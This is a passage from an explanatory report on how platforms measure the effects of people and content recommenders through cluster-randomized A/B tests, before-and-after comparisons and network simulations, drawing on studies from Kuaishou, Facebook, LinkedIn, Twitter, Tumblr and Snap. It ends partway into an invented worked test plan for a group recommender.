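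Min and colleagues attribute the higher estimates to contained spillovers. People who receive a video often share something in return, and cluster randomization captures more of that response. This is probably part of the explanation, but the gap in the number of shares is larger than it can easily account for. Suppose each share a user receives prompts r further shares, where r is less than 1. In a small ordinary test, nearly all of these leave the treatment group, and the test finds roughly the direct effect d. With clusters, 44.7% of them stay inside at each step, so the estimate is

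d × (1 + 0.447r + (0.447r)² + …) = d / (1 − 0.447r)

Even with r close to 1, this is about 1.8d, but Kuaishou's cluster estimate was 3.4 times the ordinary one. People may respond more than proportionally when several of their contacts share at once, which would widen the gap. Chance could also have contributed, because 2% of users is only about 1,500 average-sized clusters, and a single cluster near the size limit would hold more than 3% of the sample.

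Min and colleagues also simulated 900 experiments on artificial networks of 10,000 people. In the densest networks, where people had 20 contacts on average, ordinary randomization estimated the effect at 1.0 when the true launch effect was 2.2. The estimate rose in a straight line with the within-group share ratio, and extending the line to a ratio of 100% recovered the true effect almost exactly. They suggest doing the same with real experiments, which would put the effect on Kuaishou's shares at about 31%. But the simulation made users' responses proportional to their number of treated contacts, which guarantees a straight line, and the gap in the real experiment suggests that sharing on Kuaishou is less regular.

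### Recovering precision after the experiment

Retention had a much smaller effect than sharing, so it was harder to separate from chance. Kuaishou grouped its clusters into buckets and then adjusted each bucket's result for what its users had been like before the test:

adjusted outcome = outcome − θ × (predicted outcome − average prediction)

The predictions use only data from before the experiment, such as how much people in the bucket shared. The coefficient θ is the covariance of outcomes and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. Suppose 31% of the users in a bucket share videos, the prediction for that bucket is 32%, and the average prediction is 30%. With θ at 0.5, the adjusted figure is 30%, because the adjustment removes the one percentage point attributed to the kind of people in the bucket.

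A flexible prediction model can fit noise in the data and produce false positives. To prevent this, Kuaishou trained the model on some of the control buckets and used it to predict the others. This lowered the false positive rate from 8.5% to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%.

On day 28 of the 45-day test, the estimates for retention on the main app under cluster randomization were:

| Adjustment | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
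|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169% | −0.317% to 0.655% |
| One earlier measurement | 0.130% | −0.036% to 0.295% |
| Predictions from several measurements | 0.122% | 0.001% to 0.244% |

The last method, CUPAC, removed 94% of the variance, which improves precision about as much as using 16 times as many clusters. Its interval for the effect on retention only just excludes zero and includes the ordinary test's estimate of 0.05%, so there is little evidence here that the two designs disagree about retention. Min and colleagues say that the cluster test found a significant effect on retention and the ordinary test did not, but their own results mark the ordinary estimate as significant at the 5% level too.

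The evidence on sharing, the main outcome, is stronger because sharing clearly increased under both designs and the gap between the two increases is large. The experiment measured only engagement, so it can't show whether people found the new panel more useful or shared with a different mix of contacts.

People recommenders are harder to test this way because they create new ties, while Kuaishou's clusters come from existing relationships. Two recommenders could also differ in how often their suggestions cross clusters. Suppose a friend-of-friend recommender and a similarity recommender each lead every user to start d extra ties, but 60% of the first one's ties stay inside clusters and only 20% of the second one's do. Separate cluster tests would estimate effects of 1.6d ties per user for the first and 1.2d for the second, although launching either one would add 2d. The comparison would wrongly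 favor the recommender that keeps people among their existing contacts.

### Facebook's mixed experiments

Running both designs at once can also detect interference, as Martin Saveski and colleagues described in 2017. If users don't affect one another, it doesn't matter whether a person's contacts have the same version, so the two estimates should agree apart from chance, and a significant gap indicates interference. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, a 2017 paper on LinkedIn's tests, applies the idea to a change in how the site ranked its feed. A result with no gap is harder to interpret, because clusters that contain few of the relevant links will produce nearly the same estimate as an ordinary test even when users do affect one another.

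Facebook made this combination, which it calls a mixed experiment, the default in its system for network experiments. One of its published cases tested a new design for replying to Stories, the short-lived posts that friends share. The design hid most emoji behind a single button. Viewers sent 24% fewer emoji replies and 11% more text replies. Both types of randomization gave similar results because viewers' choices depended little on which design other viewers had.

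They disagreed about the people who received the replies:

| Effect on story creators | User randomization | Cluster randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji replies received | +0.7% (±2.4) | −6.4% (±0.9) |
| Text replies received | −0.1% (±0.3) | +2.0% (±0.6) |
| Creators who got any feedback | −0.2% (±0.1) | −1.2% (±0.2) |

In the ordinary test, treated and control creators both received replies from a mixture of treated and control viewers, so the number of replies they received hardly differed. Cluster randomization revealed part of the effect, a 6.4% drop in emoji replies received. That is roughly a quarter of the 24% drop in replies sent, though after a full launch the two should change by about the same percentage, because every reply sent is also a reply received. A platform can run the same check on any feature that links two people by comparing what treated users send with what they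 receive. The gap shows how much of the effect the test still misses.

In the other case, an ordinary test erred in the opposite direction, exaggerating the effect. Facebook's job listings gave more prominence to vacancies with few applicants, and the team counted applications to jobs that had none before. The ordinary test found an increase of 72%. But once a treated user had applied to such a job, later applications from control users no longer counted, which lowered the control group's figure. When the team instead randomized commuting zones, areas within which people typically travel to work, the estimate fell to 50%, with a margin of error of 18 points.

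Randomizing places also let the team measure the effect on employers, who were 17% more likely to post another job, though with a margin of error of nearly 16 points. A test that randomized individual job seekers could not have measured this, because each employer would hear from applicants in both the treatment and control groups.

Karrer and colleagues chose these two cases to illustrate the method, so the cases don't show how common strong interference is. They expect that many changes to Facebook can be tested without clusters, because the lost precision would outweigh the reduced bias. Changes to a people recommender seem likely to need clusters, since the main outcome always involves a second person.

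### Ego clusters

Sometimes a company wants to know only how people respond when their contacts get a new feature. Ordinary randomization rarely produces the right comparison. Shankar, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *A/B testing under Interference with Partial Network Information* that a user with k contacts has only a 1 in 2^k chance of having all of them in the treatment group, which is about one in a million for 20 contacts.

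LinkedIn creates these cases on purpose. It picks a member, the "ego", and assigns as many of the ego's contacts as possible to the same version. The egos can all keep the old version, which isolates the effect of their contacts, or get the same version as their contacts, which gives the combined effect. LinkedIn then compares the egos' average outcomes between the two arms.

The method needs far more people than it analyzes, with about 10 million treated members for about 200,000 egos. Each contact can belong to only one cluster, so a person who knows several egos counts towards only one of them. LinkedIn limits the share of contacts that an ego may lose in this way. If an ego loses 20% of its contacts, and half of those get the new version anyway, the share of contacts with the new version differs between the two arms by 80 percentage points instead of 100. The estimate will then be about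 20% too small if the effect is proportional to that share. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, a 2026 paper, reports that a later version of the method produced five times as many egos.

In one LinkedIn test, a new feed algorithm reduced members' engagement by 5% but led them to comment, like and reshare 16% more. An ordinary test would have measured mainly the loss. The ego-cluster test showed that people whose contacts had the new algorithm were 3.1% more engaged (p = 0.03), even though they had the old one themselves. A later test shifted attention from popular members to those who received little feedback. The egos who benefited posted 0.3% more and liked 1% more (p = 0.09 for both). LinkedIn's guidance for these tests treats p-values below 0.1 as possibly significant, a threshold that about one in ten results would pass even if the features tested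 had no effect.

An ego cluster includes a person's existing contacts and leaves out everyone further away. It therefore suits tests of feed changes better than tests of a people recommender, whose most important effect may be a tie to a stranger. Shankar and colleagues offer an approach for when a company doesn't know exactly who affects whom. Their estimator works with an ordinary randomized test and needs only a wider set of people that includes everyone who could affect a given user, such as everybody in the same area. In its basic form, it assumes that each treated contact adds a fixed amount to the outcome.

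The share of a person's contacts who are treated may be too simple a measure of exposure. In *Causal Network Motifs*, Yuan, Altenburger and Kooti (2021) argue that two people who each have half of their contacts treated could respond differently if one person's treated contacts all know each other and the other's do not. Some theories of how behaviour spreads predict a stronger response when the treated contacts know each other, while others predict a stronger response when they don't.

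### Counting messages by pair

LinkedIn also found a way to correct an ordinary A/B test after the fact for features that involve exactly two people, such as private messages. It could not randomize by cluster, because nobody can tell in advance who will write to whom. The correction, described in Saint-Jacques, Sorenson and colleagues (2019), *A Method for Measuring Network Effects of One-to-One Communication Features*, sorts the messages by which version of the feature the sender and the recipient each had.

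Applied to ties, the method works as follows. Suppose 1,000 users normally start 10 ties each, and a people recommender given to half of them raises this to 12. With partners chosen evenly from both arms, the ties are:

| Who started the tie | With a treated user | With a control user |
|---|---|---|
| Treated user | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Control user | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Ties between two treated users resemble those that would form if everyone had the recommender, and ties between two control users resemble those that would form if nobody had it. Each kind covers only a fraction of all possible pairs, so the method scales them up:

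launch effect = treated–treated ties / p² − control–control ties / (1 − p)²

With p at 0.5, this is 12,000 − 10,000, or 2,000 extra ties. Each tie counts for two users, so the gain is four ties per user, the 2d from the first example. An ordinary comparison would give a gain of two ties per user.

At LinkedIn, the correction raised the average estimated gain in messages across 20 experiments from 1.0% to 1.56%. The clearest case was Active Status, a green dot that shows which contacts are online. Only treated members could see the dots, and only on other treated members, so all their extra messages went to other treated members. The ordinary estimate was 2.3% when half of members had the feature and 3.0% when 85% did. The corrected estimates were 4.4% and 4.6%. These should be close, since the effect of a full launch shouldn't depend on the size of the test.

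Other experiments supported the method less well. In the 12 that LinkedIn ran at more than one size, the corrected estimates were consistent across sizes in seven, and the ordinary estimates in eight. Saint-Jacques and colleagues attributed most of the failures to too few days of data or to changes in the feature between rounds.

The method also assumes that the experiment does not affect ties between two control users. A friend-of-friend recommender would break this assumption over time, because two control users who connect with the same treated user gain a mutual contact and may then connect with each other. The error is probably small in a short test. The platform could repeat the calculation for ties within and between social groups to estimate how a launch would change group composition.

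The designs suit different questions:

| Design | What it can estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster randomization | Effects on users and the people they contact, including retention | Effects that cross cluster boundaries |
| Cluster and user randomization side by side | Whether interference is large, and in which direction | The full launch effect |
| Ego clusters | How people respond when their existing contacts have a feature | Effects through strangers or contacts of contacts |
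| Counting by pair | The launch effect on messages or ties | Outcomes that don't belong to a pair, such as retention |

### When both versions learn from the same data

People can affect each other without any contact if one recommender learns from all of them. Kuaishou built its clusters to keep sharing inside them, so they would do little to prevent this kind of influence.

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record videos reminding people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos slightly higher for a random 10% of users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app at night during the campaign, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, they still spent 3.6% more time there at night. The most likely reason is that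 the recommender learned from the reminders that users had an interest in celebrities it had missed, and began to suggest more of that kind of content.

The recommender also trains on everyone's behaviour. What it learned from treated users could have changed what it showed to the control group, and popular videos could have risen in the ranking for both. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make the groups more alike, so their estimates are lower bounds. They expect the bias to be small because few users were treated, the boost affected about one in 400 of the videos a treated user saw each day, recommendations depend most on each user's own history, and the platform updates its models in batches. Updating in batches does little to limit the bias in the later weeks, since the models had plenty of time to update by then. Nobody measured how much the control group's recommendations changed.

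The same could happen with a people recommender. Suppose a new version suggests more people from outside a user's social group, and some treated users accept the suggestions. A model trained on data from both arms may then suggest such people to control users too, so the test would underestimate how much the new version changes who connects with whom.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) gives this problem its name. Its principle is that a test should include the feedback loop between an algorithm and its own users, since that loop will exist after a launch, but should suppress loops between the two algorithms. It compares three designs:

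- Data diversion trains each algorithm only on the behaviour of its own users.
- User-corpus co-diversion also splits the content, so that treated users see only one part of it and control users another.
- Cluster randomization groups users who share much of the same data and assigns each group to one algorithm.

The first two methods remove data that the algorithms would have after a launch. In a test on 1% of users, data diversion would train the new algorithm on a hundredth of the usual data, which could make it look worse than it is. Cluster randomization avoids this loss if the clusters are good, but good clusters would have to group people who behave similarly, and those people may not know each other.

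Splitting the content can itself reduce the time people spend on new content from unfamiliar creators. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers at Snap, gave every test group the same algorithm. When they reduced the share of creators whose videos a group could see from 70% to 10%, time spent on this content fell by 12.3%. In a smaller group, with 2% of creators and viewers, it fell by 29.8%.

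A bigger platform may not solve this. If a few videos suit a given viewer far better than the rest, then keeping a share p of them lowers the quality of the best match by about

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means that the best matches stand out more. With α at 10 and a tenth of the videos, the loss is about 21%, whether the platform has a million videos or a billion.

For a people recommender, the "content" is other users, so this design would suggest only other treated users to treated users. In a 10% test, someone with 100 friends of friends would have about ten left as candidates. Both arms would lose candidates equally, so the comparison would be fair, but both recommenders would have far fewer good candidates than after a launch. Shen and colleagues recommend estimating this loss before the test and choosing another design if it is too large.

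## Twitter's Who to Follow: checking before-and-after studies and A/B tests by simulation

An A/B test needs some users without the feature, even when a company randomizes whole clusters. Twitter launched its people recommender, Who to Follow, on July 30, 2010, and gave it to everyone within about a week, so researchers could only compare the weeks before the launch with the weeks after it. In a simulation the true effect is known, so simulations show how far off the estimates from before-and-after comparisons and A/B tests are.

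### The launch on Twitter

Who to Follow showed three suggested accounts beside the user's feed and often named a mutual contact. Su and colleagues counted an average of 7.7 million new follows a day on Twitter in the four weeks before the launch and 9.5 million in the four weeks after the rollout, a rise of 22%.

The researchers counted all follows because clicks on the suggestions can overstate or understate the suggestions' effect, as can the joins that Facebook attributed to its group suggestions.

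The new follows were also of a slightly different kind:

| New follows | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| To accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer | 75% | 71% |
| Eventually returned by the other account | 38% | 36% |
| Closing at least one triangle | 72% | 75% |
| Median number of triangles closed | 5 | 7 |

If the original 7.7 million follows a day kept closing triangles at the old rate, about 88% of the 1.8 million extra follows must have closed a triangle. Su and colleagues did not measure whether people followed accounts similar to themselves, so we can't tell from their study how the launch affected homophily.

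### Why the most popular accounts gained most

Accounts of every size gained followers faster after the launch. The growth rate rose by about 20% on average, but by roughly 15% for accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers and 50% for those with 100,000 or more.

Su and colleagues explain part of this with a theorem that also helped explain IBM's results. Under the theorem, friend-of-friend suggestions reach accounts in proportion to their follower counts, so an account with 0.5% of all follows would get about 0.5% of all suggestions.

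Popular accounts' growth rates rose more in percentage terms because those accounts had been growing more slowly before the launch. If suggestions are proportional to followers, and users accept them equally often, the recommender adds the same number of percentage points to every account's growth rate. Accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers had been growing by about 0.3% a day, and accounts with more than a million by about 0.1%. If the recommender adds 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the smaller accounts grow about 17% faster and the largest grow 50% faster.

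These figures are close to the real ones, so slow natural growth alone could explain most of the gap. Popular accounts probably grow slowly because their followers tend to have the same followers. An account with 1,000 followers typically had about a million followers of followers, while an account with a million followers had only about ten million.

Users were also more than three times as likely to act on a suggestion of one of the most popular accounts as on an average suggestion. This figure comes from a week in October 2015, because Twitter no longer had the 2010 records. By 2015, Twitter was suggesting the most popular accounts less often per follower, probably because it had adjusted the ranking to make suggestions more varied.

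### What a before-and-after comparison assumes

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the launch. Suppose follows had already been growing by 1% a week. The midpoints of the two periods were about five weeks apart, so users would have made about 8.1 million follows a day anyway. The launch would then have raised follows by 17%, not 22%. Su and colleagues found that the increase remained statistically significant after they controlled for user growth and the day of the week.

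The comparison also assumes that nothing else affected follows at the same time. Su and colleagues write that Twitter released no other major products then, but Twitter (2010) announced two relevant features on its blog during the four weeks after the rollout. On August 10, it publicized a way for people in the US to follow accounts by text message without signing up. On August 12, it launched the Tweet Button, which let readers of other websites share pages on Twitter and could then suggest accounts to follow. Thousands of sites had added the button by August 20.

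The Tweet Button can't explain the sudden jump at the end of July, but it may have raised the four-week average. Each website chose which accounts its button suggested, such as the news outlet and the reporter. Many of these were probably popular, so the button may also have contributed to popular accounts' large gains.

Facebook's launch of People You May Know on March 26, 2008 allows a similar before-and-after comparison. In *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, Malik and Pfeffer (2016) analyzed dated friendships among users in New Orleans. They fitted one curve to the days before the launch and another to the days after it, and took the gap between the curves on launch day as the effect. Before the launch, an average of 314 friendships formed each day. The estimated jump was 201 to 319 friendships a day (64% to 102%), depending on how heavily the fit relied on the days closest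 to the launch. The number of triangles that each new friendship closed rose by about 64%, from six to almost ten.

The collectors reached only about half of the network's users, and 41% of the friendship records had no date. But these gaps could produce a jump of this size only if they changed suddenly on launch day.

How long the effect lasted is less clear. Malik and Pfeffer cite an earlier analysis of the same launch, in which about 60% of the added friendships were between people who could have connected on Facebook more than six months earlier. A new recommender can work through this backlog quickly and then has fewer obvious suggestions left. Use of IBM's Fringe widget fell for a similar reason. The jump at launch is therefore probably larger than the lasting effect on how many ties people make. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that users would have made some of the extra follows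 later without the recommender.

### Suggested and spontaneous links on Tumblr

Another approach is to compare suggested links with links that people made on their own. Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, traced how 170 million users of Flickr and the blogging site Tumblr added contacts over time. They could identify suggested links only on Tumblr, from January 2015, by checking whether a user followed a blog shortly after seeing it as a suggestion. Tumblr's recommender used both friends of friends and the topics that users chose when they signed up.

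The median suggested blog had about ten times as many followers as the median blog that users found on their own, and its contacts overlapped about four times as much with the user's. But 27% of suggested links closed no triangle, which means Tumblr made those suggestions from topics alone.

Aiello and Barbieri then tested whether suggestions made users' choices more alike. They grouped users who had joined within 30 days of one another and had made the same first few follows in the same order. In each group, some users made their next follow through a suggestion and others did not. The researchers measured the variety of these next follows with normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone follows the same blog and 1 if everyone follows a different one. If four of eight users follow one blog and the other four follow another, the entropy is 0.33.

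Across about 25,000 groups, the users who accepted suggestions made more varied choices. Aiello and Barbieri think this may be because Tumblr shuffled its suggestions or because the recommender showed people more blogs than they would have found by browsing.

This is variety among users, not among one user's contacts. If Tumblr suggested a different popular music blog to each of ten music fans, their choices would be as varied as possible, but all ten would still follow music blogs. Even with the matching, people who click on suggestions may also differ from people who search, despite having the same first few follows. The study used only the structure of the network, so like the Twitter and Facebook studies it provides no direct evidence on homophily by gender, politics or any other attribute.

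### A simulated network where the true effect is known

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, used a simulation to study effects that platform data can't show. In reviewing earlier work, they describe Tumblr's suggested links as less biased towards popular users, although Aiello and Barbieri found the opposite. This doesn't affect their own results, which come entirely from simulated users.

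Their network begins with 100 people in two equal groups. Each person has two numbers, which are close to (0, 1) in one group and (1, 0) in the other. The similarity of two people is the sum of the products of their numbers, so it is about 1 within a group and about 0 between groups. The network then grows in rounds:

1. *Strangers.* Five newcomers arrive. Each meets 100 randomly chosen people and is more likely to connect with similar ones.
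2. *Friends of friends.* Each newcomer meets 100 contacts of these new contacts and connects with each of them with a probability of 5%, whatever their group.
3. *Recommendations.* While the recommender is on, both newcomers and existing users receive suggestions and accept half of them.

The researchers tested two recommenders. The friend-of-friend recommender picks a random person who shares a contact with the user. The similarity recommender picks a person with probability proportional to e^(10 × similarity), so someone with a similarity of 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as someone with a similarity of 0. Each recommender starts in round 50 and stops in round 100, 200 or 400. The researchers ran each case five times and compared the results with networks that never had a recommender.

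### Total, delayed and indirect effects

Zhang and colleagues define the effects as follows, for any measure of the network:

total effect at time T = value at T with the recommender − value at T without it

delayed effect = total effect at T − total effect when the recommender stopped

indirect effect = total effect − direct effect

The total effect is the difference between two networks at the same moment, so changes that would have happened anyway don't distort it. A before-and-after comparison instead subtracts an earlier value for the same network, so it can include those changes.

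Indirect effects arise because a suggested tie can lead to others. Suppose the recommender connects Ana and Bo. Cem then joins, meets Ana by chance and meets Bo through Ana. The recommender did not suggest the tie between Cem and Bo, but Cem could not have met Bo through Ana if it had not connected Ana and Bo. Zhang and colleagues call this a mediated tie.

To isolate the direct effect, they run the simulation again and stop newcomers from meeting friends of friends whom they can reach only through suggested ties. Simply deleting the mediated ties would leave the network with too few ties for a fair comparison. Here is an example with invented homophily scores:

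| | When the recommender stops | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| With the recommender | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| With the recommender but no mediated ties | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Without the recommender | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The total effect is 0.20 when the recommender stops and 0.08 later, so the delayed effect is −0.12. The indirect effect is 0.04 at both times, but its share of the total effect grows from a fifth to half.

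### What the two recommenders did

The similarity recommender raised homophily and the friend-of-friend recommender lowered it. After either recommender stopped, homophily moved back towards the level it would have had without one. Suggested ties can outlast a recommender, as follows probably do on X, but in the simulation newcomers keep adding same-group and cross-group ties in the usual proportions, so the suggested ties make up a shrinking share.

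Mediated ties, the friend-of-friend ties that had a suggested tie as a bridge, slowed this return. Their share of newcomers' friend-of-friend ties grew while the recommender was on and stayed about the same after it stopped. About a third of the friend-of-friend ties without such a bridge crossed between the groups. The share was lower for mediated ties under the similarity recommender and higher under the friend-of-friend recommender, so each recommender also shifted the ties people made on their own in the same direction as its suggestions.

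Zhang and colleagues measured inequality in the number of ties with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and approaches 1 when one person has almost all of them. The similarity recommender raised inequality from the start, partly because it favoured people with more ties in both groups. The friend-of-friend recommender lowered it at first. After the recommenders stopped, inequality rose sharply in both cases, most of all after friend-of-friend suggestions.

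This later rise happened because early members had the recommender's help and newcomers did not, rather than because popular people were attracting more ties. Suppose 100 people each have 40 ties when the recommender stops, so the Gini coefficient is 0. If 100 newcomers then join with 10 ties each, the early members hold 80% of the ties but are half of the population, and the coefficient rises to 0.30 even though nobody has lost a tie. When users dropped an old tie for each suggestion they accepted, so that the recommender did not give anyone extra ties, the effect on inequality also faded.

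Changing other parts of the model changed the results:

- When users preferred suggestions of similar people, homophily was higher under both recommenders. This fits the earlier threshold calculation, in which the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions depended on whom people accepted.
- When a majority of 60% preferred the minority to its own members, the friend-of-friend recommender raised homophily in the majority and lowered it in the minority. Majority members were often already connected to the minority members they could reach through a contact, so most of the remaining candidates were from the majority.
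- Choosing friends of friends at random lowered clustering, while ranking them with the Adamic-Adar index raised it sharply.

### A homophily index with a shifted zero

Zhang and colleagues define the homophily of a group g as

H = (ties inside g / all ties that touch g) − g's share of the population

They intend the second term to be the share that chance mixing would produce, but it isn't. With two equal groups and random mixing, a quarter of all ties fall inside the first group, a quarter inside the second and half between them. Three-quarters of ties therefore touch the first group, and a third of those fall inside it. The index is 1/3 − 1/2 ≈ −0.17, when it should be 0.

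The error arises because the formula counts each tie once. A tie inside the group has both of its ends there, so counting tie-ends, as Coleman's index does, gives the right baseline. With two equal groups, the printed index corresponds to these values:

| Printed index | Ties touching the group that are inside it | Tie-ends that lead back to the group | Coleman's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 33% | 50% | 0 |
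| 0 | 50% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 80% | 89% | 0.78 |

Zhang and colleagues describe their starting network, with an index of about 0.10, as slightly homophilic. If they calculated the index using the formula as printed, three-quarters of people's contacts were in their own group, which is fairly strong homophily.

Another of their results suggests that the index did not use tie-ends. They report that about a third of friend-of-friend ties crossed between the groups. If 75% of ties stay inside a group, 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 38% of friends of friends are in the other group. If the index had used tie-ends, a value of 0.10 would mean that 60% of ties stay inside, and 48% of friends of friends would be in the other group. The reported third is much closer to 38%.

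When group sizes are fixed, the printed index and Coleman's index rise and fall together, so the shifted zero doesn't change which recommender raised homophily and which lowered it. But because of the shift, an index slightly below zero doesn't show that people prefer the other group.

### How far the usual studies miss

Because the true effects are known, Zhang and colleagues could check what a before-and-after study would have found. Homophily was stable without a recommender, so the study would have measured the effects on homophily accurately. Clustering fell as the network grew, with or without a recommender, so the study would have made the friend-of-friend recommender's reduction in clustering look about twice as large as it was and given the wrong sign for the similarity recommender's effect. Suppose clustering starts at 0.24 and would fall to 0.14 without a recommender, but falls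 only to 0.18 with one. The true effect is +0.04, but a before-and-after study would give −0.06.

The studies of Twitter and Facebook are less exposed to this problem because they compared a few weeks or fitted the trend on each side of the launch. A study comparing a platform's network today with its network five years ago would be much more exposed.

The researchers also simulated A/B tests. To measure homophily, they gave the recommender to one whole group and not to the other. An invented example shows why this needs an adjustment. Each group has 100 ties inside it, and 50 ties connect the two groups. When a group gets the recommender, its members start 20 new ties inside the group and 20 to the other group.

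| | Ties inside the group | Ties between groups | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Both groups have it | 120 | 90 | 57% |
| Test: group with it | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| Test: group without it | 100 | 70 | 59% |

A launch would lower the share of ties inside a social group by about 10 percentage points. Simply comparing the two test groups makes the recommender appear to raise it by 4 points, because the control group receives 20 outside ties and gains none inside. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by doubling the suggested ties that the treated group forms with the control group and removing suggested ties from the control group. In the example, this gives 120 inside ties and 90 outside ties for the treated group, and 100 and 50 for the control group, which exactly reproduces the effect of a launch.

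In the simulation, the estimates were still wrong after these adjustments:

| Measure | Who got the recommender | Similarity recommender | Friend-of-friend recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily | One whole group | Too high | Too low |
| Clustering | A random half of users | Accurate | Far too low |
| Inequality in ties | A random half of users | Too low | Too low |

The friend-of-friend recommender actually lowered homophily, but Zhang and colleagues write only that the test "underestimate[d]" its impact. This could mean that the test showed too small a reduction, or that it gave too low a value and so showed too large a reduction.

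Most estimates became worse over time. One likely reason is that removing suggested ties from the control group does not remove the mediated ties that grew out of them. The recommender also draws its suggestions from a network in which only some users receive them, and that network becomes less like the one a full launch would produce.

Giving the recommender to one whole group would be even riskier on a real platform. The simulated groups differ only in their position, but if a company gave a recommender only to women, it could not separate the recommender's effect from other differences between women and men. A test that randomizes many clusters, as Kuaishou's did, avoids this particular problem.

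In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, interference comes from new ties. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) uses five types of artificial network, with up to a billion users, to examine a simpler kind, in which people who post more lead their friends to post more. In one version of its model, an A/B test finds about 1 − ρ of the launch effect, where ρ describes how strongly a small change spreads from person to person. If ρ is 0.4, the test finds about 60% of the effect. A company that can measure ρ can therefore roughly correct its estimate. The results of Zhang and colleagues don't lead to such a simple correction, because the size and direction of the error depended on the recommender, the measure and the time.

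### What the model leaves out

In the model, only newcomers form ties on their own, while existing users gain ties only from newcomers or suggestions. Zhang and colleagues expect that indirect effects might be larger if existing users also met people through their suggested contacts. They also kept each person's group and characteristics fixed, so contacts could not influence one another's opinions.

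The simulated friend-of-friend recommender treats all friends of friends equally, and in the main runs users are equally likely to accept any of them, as in the proof by Abebe and colleagues. On Facebook and Twitter, the launches increased the number of triangles that each new tie closed, which suggests that both platforms favoured people with many mutual contacts. The finding that friend-of-friend suggestions lower homophily may therefore not apply to these platforms.

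The simulated network is also small, reaching about 2,100 people after 400 rounds if nobody leaves. The researchers did not fit it to platform data, and they did not measure engagement or perceived usefulness. The simulation is better evidence that A/B tests and before-and-after studies can fail than of how large the errors would be on LinkedIn or Facebook.

### When a platform switches its recommender on

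*A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) varied when the recommender started, whereas Zhang and colleagues varied when it stopped. The recommender suggests posts instead of people, but users can follow people whose posts they see, so it changes ties roughly as X's algorithmic feed does. Koley and Digrajkar simulated 100 users for 50 steps and switched the recommender on at step 10, 25 or 40.

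The main outcome was transitivity, the share of pairs with a mutual contact who are themselves connected. It was 0.27 when the recommender started at step 10 and 0.24 when it started at step 40, so starting later lowered it by about 10%. In their abstract and conclusion, Koley and Digrajkar mistakenly say that starting early lowered transitivity, but their detailed results and explanation both fit a reduction from starting late.

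They argue that an early recommender shows people similar content, and so similar authors, before they have made many ties of their own. When it starts later, users have already formed ties between clusters, and these ties remain. The researchers attribute 58% of the difference to these early ties. Starting later also made the content users saw 9% more diverse, while engagement differed by less than 8%.

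However, the comparison is flawed because all the simulations ended at step 50, so the early recommender ran for 40 steps and the late one for only 10. Recommendations raised clustering in this model, so the late recommender would produce less clustering even if the starting time made no difference. Koley and Digrajkar attribute only 15% of the effect to the smaller number of recommendations, but measuring each network after the same number of steps with the recommender would have been a more direct test.

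The effect also shrank as networks grew, from 8% with 1,000 users to 6% with 5,000 and 5% with 10,000. At 10,000 users, where only three runs were feasible, it was no longer statistically significant. In a preliminary test, giving users more varied posting rates reduced the effect from 10% to 7%. Like LinkedIn's network diversity, transitivity doesn't measure homophily.

Koley and Digrajkar suggest that a new community on a network such as Mastodon, where volunteers run separate servers, could randomize when its recommender starts and measure clustering after 30 days. Randomizing the start date across many new communities, instead of within one, would largely avoid interference. Following each community for the same number of days after its recommender starts would separate the effect of timing from the effect of duration.

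## A worked test plan for a group recommender

IBM's researchers measured engagement, perceived usefulness and group composition, but randomized individual users. Kuaishou randomized clusters but measured only engagement. The example below combines IBM's measures with Kuaishou's cluster randomization in one live test. The platform and its numbers are invented.

The platform has 1 million users, who add contacts and join groups. The company that runs it wants to add a panel that suggests three groups at a time, ranked by how many of the user's contacts belong to each group and how well the group's topic fits what the user reads. About 30% of users have a university degree, and 2% speak a minority language at home. The company wants to know whether the panel leads people to groups they value, and whether it separates them by education or language.

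### Who gets the panel, and when

The platform first divides its users into 2,000 clusters of about 500, using messages, contacts and shared groups from the previous three months. Min and colleagues recommend capping the largest cluster at 0.1% to 1% of all users, so the platform allows no cluster above 1,000 users.

It then pairs clusters that have similar past activity and similar numbers of minority-language speakers, and randomly gives the panel to one cluster in each pair. People in the other cluster keep finding groups through search and friends' invitations. The panel can suggest any group, even one whose members are mostly in the other arm, because splitting the groups between the arms would have the same drawback as splitting the videos did at Snap.

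| Period | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks before | Builds clusters, records past behaviour, publishes the analysis plan |
| Weeks 1–16 | Shows the panel in 1,000 clusters, with surveys in weeks 4 and 16 |
| Weeks 17–28, if it launches | Adds the panel in 800 control clusters and removes it from 200 treated ones |
| Until week 52 | Keeps 200 control clusters without the panel |

### Joins, later activity and leaving

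The platform counts joins by any route, not only clicks on the panel's suggestions. It uses three measures, each averaged over everyone assigned to an arm:

- *Joins* are the groups a user joins in weeks 9 to 12.
- *Later activity* is the number of those groups in which the user posts, comments or reacts on at least two separate days in the four weeks after joining.
- *Leaving* is the number of those groups that the user leaves or mutes within the same four weeks.

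Dividing by all assigned users matters most for leaving. Suppose the results per 100 users are:

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Groups joined | 40 | 60 |
| Groups left or muted | 10 | 24 |
| Groups kept | 30 | 36 |
| Leaving as a share of joins | 25% | 40% |

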